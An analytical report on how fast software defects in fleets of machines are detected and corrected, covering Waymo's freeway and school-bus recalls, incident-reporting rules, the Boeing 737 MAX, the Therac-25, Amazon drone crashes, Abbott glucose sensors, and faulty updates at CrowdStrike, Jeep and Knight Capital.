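The May restriction kept the cars off freeways for 37 days. Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall and reported it on 12 June, the date given in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software in all the cars capable of driverless operation. The software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do to help a car that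 had entered a zone.

Waymo states in its amended filing that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates it to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The cars may have returned before passengers did, but Waymo does not distinguish between the two in the filing.

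The correction appeared to work for about three months. Waymo's cars then had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the next recall on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and officers had to block it with their cruisers.

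California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. It called the operation an "imminent hazard" and said the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway travel in its other markets but continued to offer rides on ordinary streets. According to Freedom Bunker, rules the department adopted on 28 April gave it the power to impose such targeted restrictions. This let it act against freeway driving instead of closing the whole service, as it had done with Cruise.

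On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries. AutoSpies reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which would be about 600 more than in June. More than seven months after the first entry in Phoenix, no remedy had kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes.

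A second recall filed that day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove on and crashed. The company completed its update to fix the defect on 6 November, almost six months after the crash and 13 days before it filed the recall.

### What companies must report, and how soon

A regulator can shorten the time it takes to notice a defect only if it learns about the incidents the defect causes. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone dies, someone goes to hospital for treatment or a pedestrian is hit. Companies report less serious crashes monthly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck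 a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and submitted the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026).

This system helped expose the defect involving gates and chains because it caused collisions. NHTSA's May 2024 investigation began with 22 reports, 17 of them about collisions, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. But the order's deadlines do not apply when a car passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, its summary listed one report, from the media, and none from the manufacturer.

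Federal recall rules also give a manufacturer five working days to notify NHTSA once it determines that a safety defect exists. The recall therefore follows soon after the company's decision, but that decision can come long after the first event. On 1 May 2025, Waymo's safety board decided to recall the software used in vehicles that had hit gates and chains, more than four months after the company had finished replacing that software.

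The European Union's AI Act creates a similar duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident soon after establishing that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a near miss at a school bus would not normally qualify.

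Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Even then, Article 73 will not directly cover most robotaxis, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

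Neither deadline would have helped much with the school buses or the construction zones. A rule requiring companies to report repeated traffic violations, even without a crash, would be more useful. California has moved partly in this direction by letting police cite companies for their cars' violations, but an officer still has to see the violation or a camera has to record it.

### Do markets and regulators correct unsafe companies?

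Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies have good reasons not to deploy AI they cannot control. A poorly controlled system makes too many expensive errors to be good business, and regulation further discourages deploying one. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records have lost out to more careful ones. Cruise fits this account, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business little more than a year after California suspended Cruise's permits.

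California's freeway order also supports the argument. Philip Koopman said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that it showed regulators acting more firmly than before. He added that Waymo needs freeways to compete for airport trips, a large part of its potential business. The risk of losing those trips gives Waymo a strong financial reason to make its cars recognise construction zones. Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, which California could not have required.

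The school bus case is harder to reconcile with it. The children at risk were not Waymo's customers, and passengers had little reason to choose another taxi because of what happened to a bus in Austin. The school district had the best evidence but no power to stop the cars, and Waymo refused its request. NHTSA began investigating before Waymo decided on its correction, but did not open a query into whether the correction had worked until a year after installation.

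Waymo has also acted when its cars put people outside them at risk. In May it took its cars off freeways after they had endangered construction workers, before California ordered it to do anything. Cost may explain some of the difference. Keeping cars off a few roads during storms costs little, while stopping every school morning and afternoon would take them out of service at busy times.

In both the school bus and freeway cases, Waymo found a cause and installed new software across the fleet, but the dangerous behaviour then returned or continued. These repeated events make it less safe to assume that a defect will be corrected quickly or on the first attempt. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument allows for mistakes along the way.

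California's order requires Waymo to satisfy the department that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. In June, Waymo had returned them on its own judgement, and the November entries showed that it had been too confident. The order will probably keep the cars off freeways longer than Waymo would choose, but it gives someone outside the company time to check the correction before construction workers have to depend on it.

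### Few injuries, and how much they prove

The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is that these defects have hurt few people. Potter reports that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The company has a commercial interest in those comparisons, and the results depend partly on which human drivers and roads it chooses. Still, an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

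Raw crash counts can make the fleet look worse than it is. Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California by 19 November 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). But Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, taking its cars off the road can also cause harm. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure) and Waymo has 82% fewer. Moving a million miles of taxi trips from Waymo to human drivers would then add about 3.3 injury crashes. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus.

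This is a serious argument against suspending a whole service over a rare defect, but a weaker one against a narrow restriction. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during the hours the district named, much as it later kept them away from areas where flooding was likely. Most trips could have continued, perhaps with a detour.

An average crash rate is also a poor measure of the danger from a particular defect. Most of Waymo's miles are on ordinary roads with no construction workers nearby, so a dangerous response to a closed lane barely affects the rate until somebody is hit. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions, but if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in one, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of the 11 did. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect people and brake, but 11 incidents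 are too few to confirm that, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several workers.

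## How quickly have malfunctions in aircraft and medical devices been caught?

In two cases that officials later investigated, the same model of airliner or hospital machine stayed in service for months after it first killed or injured someone. The people responsible could have stopped it at any time, but they had not recognised a shared defect or had misjudged how dangerous it was. Stopping such a machine only requires its owner to leave it switched off, which is simpler than ordering every robotaxi off the freeways, and a robotaxi company can do that within a day. In two accidents with delivery drones, the next drone failed within minutes.

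| Machine | First known accident | Next accident | Fleet taken out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation therapy machine | 3 June 1985 | 53 days later | After 617 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX airliner | 29 October 2018 | 132 days later | After 135 days |
| Amazon MK30 drone, Oregon | 16 December 2024 | 4 minutes later | The following month |
| Amazon MK30 drone, Arizona | 1 October 2025 | 9 minutes later | The next day |

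### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to raise the nose in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because an aircraft can stall if that angle is too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so if that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could raise it again with switches on the control column, but soon after they released the switches, MCAS repeated the push because the reading was still high. A faulty sensor set off MCAS in both 737 MAX crashes, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

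Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 more.

Pilots could disable the system with two cockpit switches. Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing and regulators had assumed a crew would recognise the malfunction and override it within a few seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of that assumption. FAA guidance allowed pilots four seconds to recognise and react when the tail moved without their command. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted the result in at least six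 internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It relied on pilots to control a failure, much as car makers rely on drivers, but these pilots didn't know the system existed. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. They didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning.

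Boeing described MCAS to airlines about two weeks after the Lion Air crash. Its engineers therefore understood the mechanism early, but recognising how often it would kill people took longer. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the defect would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. Spread evenly over 45 years, that is one crash every three years.

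A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots on 27 November that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". At one crash every three years, the chance of a crash in six weeks is about 4%. That is a high risk, since a single crash could kill well over a hundred people, but it may have looked tolerable to people who expected the fix on time. At the same rate, the chance of a crash within 132 days is about 11%, and it should have been far lower while only a small part of the eventual fleet was flying. The early second crash suggests that even the FAA's estimate was too low, though one event is weak evidence.

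Flights continued mainly because officials trusted the pilots. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff that the reliance on one sensor had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit design was "based on pilot intervention and action". Boeing also drew attention to the Lion Air crew's response. After one crash, poor maintenance or piloting seemed a reasonable explanation, and both had played a part. The Ethiopian crash made it much harder to believe that the problem was confined to Lion Air. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

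The House staff, quoted by Good Morning America, accused Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with the public's safety". That judgement is easier in hindsight, and both maintained that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. But the simulator result was six years old when the Lion Air plane crashed, and it should at least have made Boeing doubt that it could rely on pilots as the backup while it prepared a fix.

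### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could severely burn the patient. The previous model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software in the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

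Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses.

| Date | Place | What happened | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The patient felt intense heat and later had burns on her chest and back | None; AECL told the hospital that the beam could not have done it |
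| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | The display showed "no dose", and the operator tried again four times | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Red stripes appeared on the patient's hip | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The display showed "Malfunction 54" and too low a dose | An electric shock |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The display showed "Malfunction 54" again | A software fault |
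| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | The display showed no dose from the treatment, and the patient felt a burning in his chest | Another software fault |

A typical dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The patients in the Marietta, Hamilton and first Tyler accidents each received an estimated 13,000 to 25,000 rads. Three of the six overdosed patients died from their overdoses or related complications.

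The six overdoses in 593 days averaged one every 99 days across all 11 machines, but only one every three years for each machine, so no hospital was likely to see a pattern on its own. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose.

Each injury also had a plausible explanation. In Marietta, the patient's cancer doctor at first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction. In Yakima, the staff learned that the patient slept with a heating pad. They X-rayed the pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. The slotted trays that would have matched had already been thrown away. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing the error and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found no such problem. The machine was treating patients again on 7 April, and four days later it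 gave another patient a fatal overdose.

AECL made these explanations more convincing by telling hospitals that others had not had similar accidents. In February 1986 it wrote to the Yakima hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose, and the Marietta patient had sued. A month later, according to his account in Leveson and Turner, the physicist in Tyler asked AECL about other overdoses, and it said it knew of none.

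AECL responded quickly to the Hamilton accident but probably misidentified the cause. Within a week it had begun a recall, advising US hospitals to check the turntable by eye before each treatment. It blamed a small switch that reported the turntable's position, although it could not make the switch fail. It then redesigned that part of the machine and claimed to have made it at least 100,000 times safer. The physicist in Yakima later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff didn't suspect an overdose.

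The breakthrough came from the hospital in Tyler, where the same operator had treated both patients and remembered exactly what she had typed. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could produce the error at will. In both cases she had entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change made in that time. When it did, the turntable moved into position for electrons while other settings stayed as they were for X-rays.

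An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then reproduced it. The accident that revealed the fault came 312 days after the first known overdose, and demonstrating the fault took only a day or two more. Hager's hospital had had two accidents within three weeks, with the same operator, correction and error message, which gave him an advantage over the other hospitals.

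The Therac-25 remained dangerous after the fault was demonstrated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared it defective on 2 May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while AECL repeatedly revised its plan for fixing the machine. A different mistake caused the overdose of January 1987. A counter that could hold no number above 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a section of code, and the software skipped its check of the turntable when the counter was zero. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

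An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose, but nobody had installed them in nine months. On 10 February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The FDA no longer trusted a software fix alone, so the correction AECL completed that summer included hardware that could shut off the beam without the software.

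### When the next machine fails within minutes

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a mock house, climbed to 217 feet, then cut power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, another drone also cut power to its propellers and fell from 183 feet above a taxiway (DroneXL, 2025).

Amazon's MK30 drones crashed after rain caused false readings from their lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the software shut down the propellers as if the drones had landed. The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM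 SERVICES LLC MK30*.

Earlier Amazon drones had metal prongs called squat switches, which physically confirmed a landing. Amazon left them off the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. If the software had required both the lidar and a switch to signal a landing before it cut the power, a lidar error alone would not have made either drone fall.

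Four minutes is long enough to notice that a drone has crashed, but too short to diagnose a lidar fault. If the other drone was still on the ground, its operator could have kept it there. If it was already flying, an order to land would have helped only if it got low enough before its lidar malfunctioned in the same way. Amazon could have reduced the danger further by testing one updated drone in the rain before flying any others.

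The accidents in Tolleson, Arizona, are recorded in more detail. A crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 a.m. on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground staff checked the area for obstacles at 6:58 and found none. The crane operator raised the boom between 7:30 and 8:00, and the staff were not due to check again until about midday. At 9:49 an Amazon MK30 drone flying at about 200 feet hit the boom, according to the NTSB account in NTSB Reports (2025). Nothing on the drone had broken beforehand, but Amazon's route planning had not accounted for a crane raised between checks.

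Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the flight times for two drones that hit the same crane. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. The second had already done its flight checks but did not leave the delivery centre until 9:56:25, more than seven minutes later. It hit the crane at about 9:58, while the crane operator was still examining the first impact. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

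Amazon could have kept the second drone on the ground with a rule that when a drone stops transmitting in flight, no other drone leaves on the same route until someone knows why. Applying that rule required knowing only that a drone was lost, not that there was a crane. Some lost signals would be harmless radio failures, but they would delay deliveries by only a few minutes. Checking for obstacles more often would have prevented both collisions, though it would have taken more staff time every day.

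Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the next day and said they would resume the day after that (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). An association of aircraft owners and pilots argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem (Flying, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). The timing of the crashes supports that view, because each drone flew its route as planned and Amazon had no effective way to stop the next one.

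The F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan in February 2007 all lost navigation together when they crossed the international date line. Every pilot knew at once that the fault was shared, and the location strongly suggested the cause. Grounding other aircraft could not help the ones already over the ocean. They followed their refuelling tankers, which didn't have the defect, back to Hawaii in good weather. The outcome might have been very different if the fighters had been alone or in cloud.

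### Glucose sensors that read too low

People with diabetes wear continuous glucose sensors to help decide what to eat and how much insulin to take. Some sensors send their readings to a pump that adjusts the insulin automatically. If a sensor reads too low, it can lead a person to eat unnecessary sugar or skip insulin they need, and a pump using the same reading would also hold insulin back. The harm can build up over hours or days while the device appears to work normally.

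Abbott (2025) announced on 24 November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors had this fault. Abbott had found it through internal testing and traced it to one production line, which had made about three million of the sensors sold in the United States. About half of these had been used or had expired before the warning. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault worldwide, according to the FDA (2025). By 7 January 2026, the number of reported injuries had risen to 860, with no further deaths, according to FOX 13 News' *FDA* (2026). The announcement may have prompted some of the later reports.

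Abbott described these injuries and deaths as potentially associated with the fault. People with diabetes can have dangerous glucose levels even when their sensors work, so it is hard to prove that a sensor caused a particular injury. Only 57 of the first 736 injuries, and none of the deaths, were in the United States. If all of the 1.5 million US sensors no longer in circulation had been worn, there was one reported injury for every 26,000 sensors. At that rate, a clinic with 500 patients who each used a new sensor every two weeks would see about one injury every two years. Doctors therefore had little chance of spotting the fault from their own patients, even though far more of these sensors were in use than Therac-25s.

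Abbott didn't say when it received the first report, so outsiders cannot tell how long the correction took. No published study seems to measure the time from first report to recall across many medical devices. Researchers doing such a study would also need to check whether each recall fixed the problem. AECL sent its first Therac-25 recall letter only 59 days after the Marietta overdose, but Therac-25 machines overdosed four more patients after that.

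### What a connected fleet can speed up

Scattered reports are the easiest cause of delay to remove. When the Therac-25 accidents happened, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

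Without waiting for Congress, the hospitals formed a user group in 1986 and compared problems and the safeguards some had added themselves. At a meeting in March 1987, users, regulators and AECL agreed in one day on what to change, according to a Canadian regulator cited by Leveson and Turner. If the machines had been connected and had sent their errors to one office, staff there could have compared them from the start. But someone would still have had to pick out the important errors. One therapist saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all of them harmless, and the machines had no record of which patients later developed burns.

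Detailed logs can also help rule out plausible but wrong explanations. A record of each keystroke and its timing might have let AECL find the Tyler fault without Hager's experiments. Hospitals asked for a printed record, but AECL replied that the computer didn't have enough memory. A modern fleet can store such data easily, and engineers can replay an incident in simulation instead of relying on what an operator remembers.

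Logs are less useful when the machine's measurements are wrong. The Therac-25's strong beam overwhelmed its radiation detectors, so they showed a low dose or none while the patient was receiving a massive one. Amazon's drones would have logged a landing at 217 feet, and an Abbott sensor would have logged a low glucose level that the patient didn't have. To detect these errors, a company needs another measurement that doesn't share the fault, such as a squat switch or a finger-prick blood test.

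A good safeguard can hide a defect. The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, contained the same software error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but separate circuits stopped its beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use the machine. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found the reason only after hearing about the Tyler accidents. A connected fleet could count every time a safeguard acts, even when nobody is hurt. A rise in that count after a software update or a change of operators would give engineers a reason to look for a defect.

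Connection does least to correct misplaced confidence in a machine's safety record. By the rule applied earlier to the school bus violations, treating 500 patients in Tyler without an overdose showed only that the overdose rate was probably below one patient in 167. A large fleet gives a much tighter limit, but only for the conditions the fleet has met. Thousands of hours of safe use had revealed neither of the known Therac-25 software faults, both of which depended on an operator pressing a key within a narrow interval. Similarly, 17 months of passenger flights before the Lion Air crash gave almost no information about how crews would cope when MCAS failed. Boeing's simulator test did provide that information, and if Boeing had shared the result, the FAA could have questioned the four-second assumption before the aircraft carried any passengers.

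## How fast does a faulty software update spread, and what stops it?

A company can replace the software on its machines over the same connection it uses to collect their logs. A mistake in the new software can reach thousands of machines before anyone sees one fail. Amazon's delivery drones became vulnerable to rain after such an update. The number of machines that receive a faulty update depends on how often they check for new software and how soon the company withdraws the update.

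### From build to installation

Engineers build an update from program code and configuration data, such as maps, thresholds or rules. They test the package and release it by putting it on a server where machines can fetch it. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) describes how a car's telematics unit, the computer that handles its mobile connection, downloads the package, verifies it and passes it to the computers that control particular parts, such as the engine. Each of those computers installs its own new software.

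Verification confirms that an update package is genuine and intact but not that the software works, so a car will accept a faulty package from its manufacturer.

| Step | Who can still stop a fault | How |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Engineers | Review the change before it enters the package |
| Test | Testers | Reject the package |
| Release | The company | Hold the package back, or offer it to a few machines first |
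| Download | The company | Withdraw the package, which protects machines that have not fetched it |
| Installation | The owner, if the machine asks | Decline or wait |
| Use | The owner or operator | Switch the machine off |
| Return to the old version | The company or a technician | Send or install the earlier software |

Before release, one person can protect every machine by saying no. Afterwards, the company is racing against its own machines. Suppose they check for updates at random times, on average once every *τ* minutes, and install whatever they find. If the company withdraws a faulty package after *T* minutes, the share of machines that already have it is:

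*share = 1 − e^(−T/τ)*

If the company takes 78 minutes to withdraw a faulty update, the update reaches almost every machine that checks for updates every ten minutes, about a fifth of those that check every six hours, and about 5% of those that check once a day.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the most disruptive faulty update on record. Its Falcon software includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on a Friday, the company released new detection rules for Windows computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). An error in one set of rules made the sensor try to read memory outside the area it was supposed to use. The sensor could not recover, and Windows crashed.

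CrowdStrike withdrew the rules at 05:27. By then, according to a Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, they had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was an average of 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers that hospitals and airlines could not work without.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. But the company treated detection rules as configuration data and sent them out without these stages, so that customers could respond quickly to new kinds of attack. Delaying the rules would have left computers exposed for longer, but the distinction between code and data made less sense, because either can crash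 a computer.

The main check on the rules was an automated validator, which had a bug and passed the faulty set. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Software is Infrastructure* that tests are also software and can contain bugs. CrowdStrike also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier sets of rules of the same type. Those four sets had all worked, but they contained different data, so they were weak evidence that the fifth would work.

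Withdrawing the rules protected computers that connected after 05:27. It did much less for computers that were already crashing and restarting repeatedly, because many could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround, which was to start each of these computers in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If every repair had taken 15 minutes, an invented figure, repairing 8.5 million computers would have taken more than two million hours.

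About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was nearly 11 days after the faulty file's release, about 200 times as long as the company took to withdraw it. Many customers recovered within hours, but the speed of the slowest repairs depended on how many technicians the customer had.

CrowdStrike promised to release its detection rules in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them. In October 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and the FBI published guidance that "all code and configuration changes" should pass through defined phases before reaching customers, with no stated exception for data.

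### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, FCA US, the company that makes Jeeps, sent out a faulty update for the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Owners could refuse it, because they had to click on a message to install it. But Bell (2025) reported in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that it was an update to the infotainment system, so owners had no reason to expect that it could affect how the vehicle drove.

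According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the new software could interrupt communication between the telematics unit, which handles the car's mobile connection, and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. The drive computer might then reset itself, and if it did so on the road, the car lost power without warning. The two systems were so tightly coupled that a fault in the telematics unit could cut power to the wheels.

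One owner installed the update in the morning and lost power later that day at 70 mph on an interstate, according to a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*. The driver reached the shoulder, eventually restarted the Jeep and drove about five miles before it lost power again. A Jeep that failed immediately after installation would probably have been parked in a driveway, so the delay made the defect more dangerous. It also made the failure harder to connect with the update.

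On Friday evening, a Jeep customer support representative warned owners on a forum not to install the update and said the company had already withdrawn it, Red Hot Cyber reported. On Saturday evening, FCA US sent out a correction that restored the previous version. Owners didn't have to click anything this time, but they had to switch the vehicle on somewhere with good mobile coverage and leave it on for at least ten minutes. Bell thinks the Friday release probably made matters worse, because the trouble began outside working hours and some dealers did not know the cause.

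The formal process started later, on Tuesday 14 October, when NHTSA told FCA US that it had received more than 200 complaints. The company's safety office opened an investigation the same day. Three days later it filed a recall for 24,238 vehicles in the United States, assuming all of them had the defect. The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada. As of 15 October, FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries, though a loss of power on a motorway could easily have caused a crash.

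FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), a dealer notice of 23 October, describes restoring the old software as an interim measure and forbids dealers to sell the affected vehicles until a final remedy is ready. The company was still developing that remedy when it wrote to owners on 20 November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), an unofficial copy of the recall entry.

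### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A faulty software update cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges.

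In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a retail trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a flag that selected which function the router used. The same flag had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

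Knight installed the new software on the router's eight servers in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

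Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails about the router before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a huge position building soon after the market opened, but could not tell where it came from because its account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and its display lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

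In one attempt at a repair, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old software on those servers still contained Power Peg. Customers' orders now carried a flag that the old software interpreted differently, so incoming orders switched on Power Peg there too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version is still compatible with the systems and data around it.

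Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted trading even if nobody knew the cause. If the loss grew evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million. But an engineer who disconnects a broker's main router during trading hours also stops customers' legitimate orders, and may hesitate to do so without a rule that permits it.

### What a staged release can detect

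A staged release works best against a defect like CrowdStrike's, which seems to have crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded the file. Sending the file to 100 computers first and waiting a few minutes would very probably have been enough to reveal the defect.

Rarer defects need far more use before they show themselves. If a defect causes a failure in a fraction *p* of trips, and each trip is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* trips is:

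*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a defect causes one failure in 10,000 trips, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 26% after 3,000 trips and about 95% after 30,000. The table shows how long this takes for the hypothetical fleet introduced at the start, with 3,000 cars each making 25 trips a day. The last column assumes that the company withdraws the update one day after the first failure.

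| Cars with the update | Trips a day | Time to complete 30,000 trips | Further failures before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | 750 | 40 days | 0.075 |
| 300 (10%) | 7,500 | 4 days | 0.75 |
| 3,000 (all) | 75,000 | 10 hours | 7.5 |

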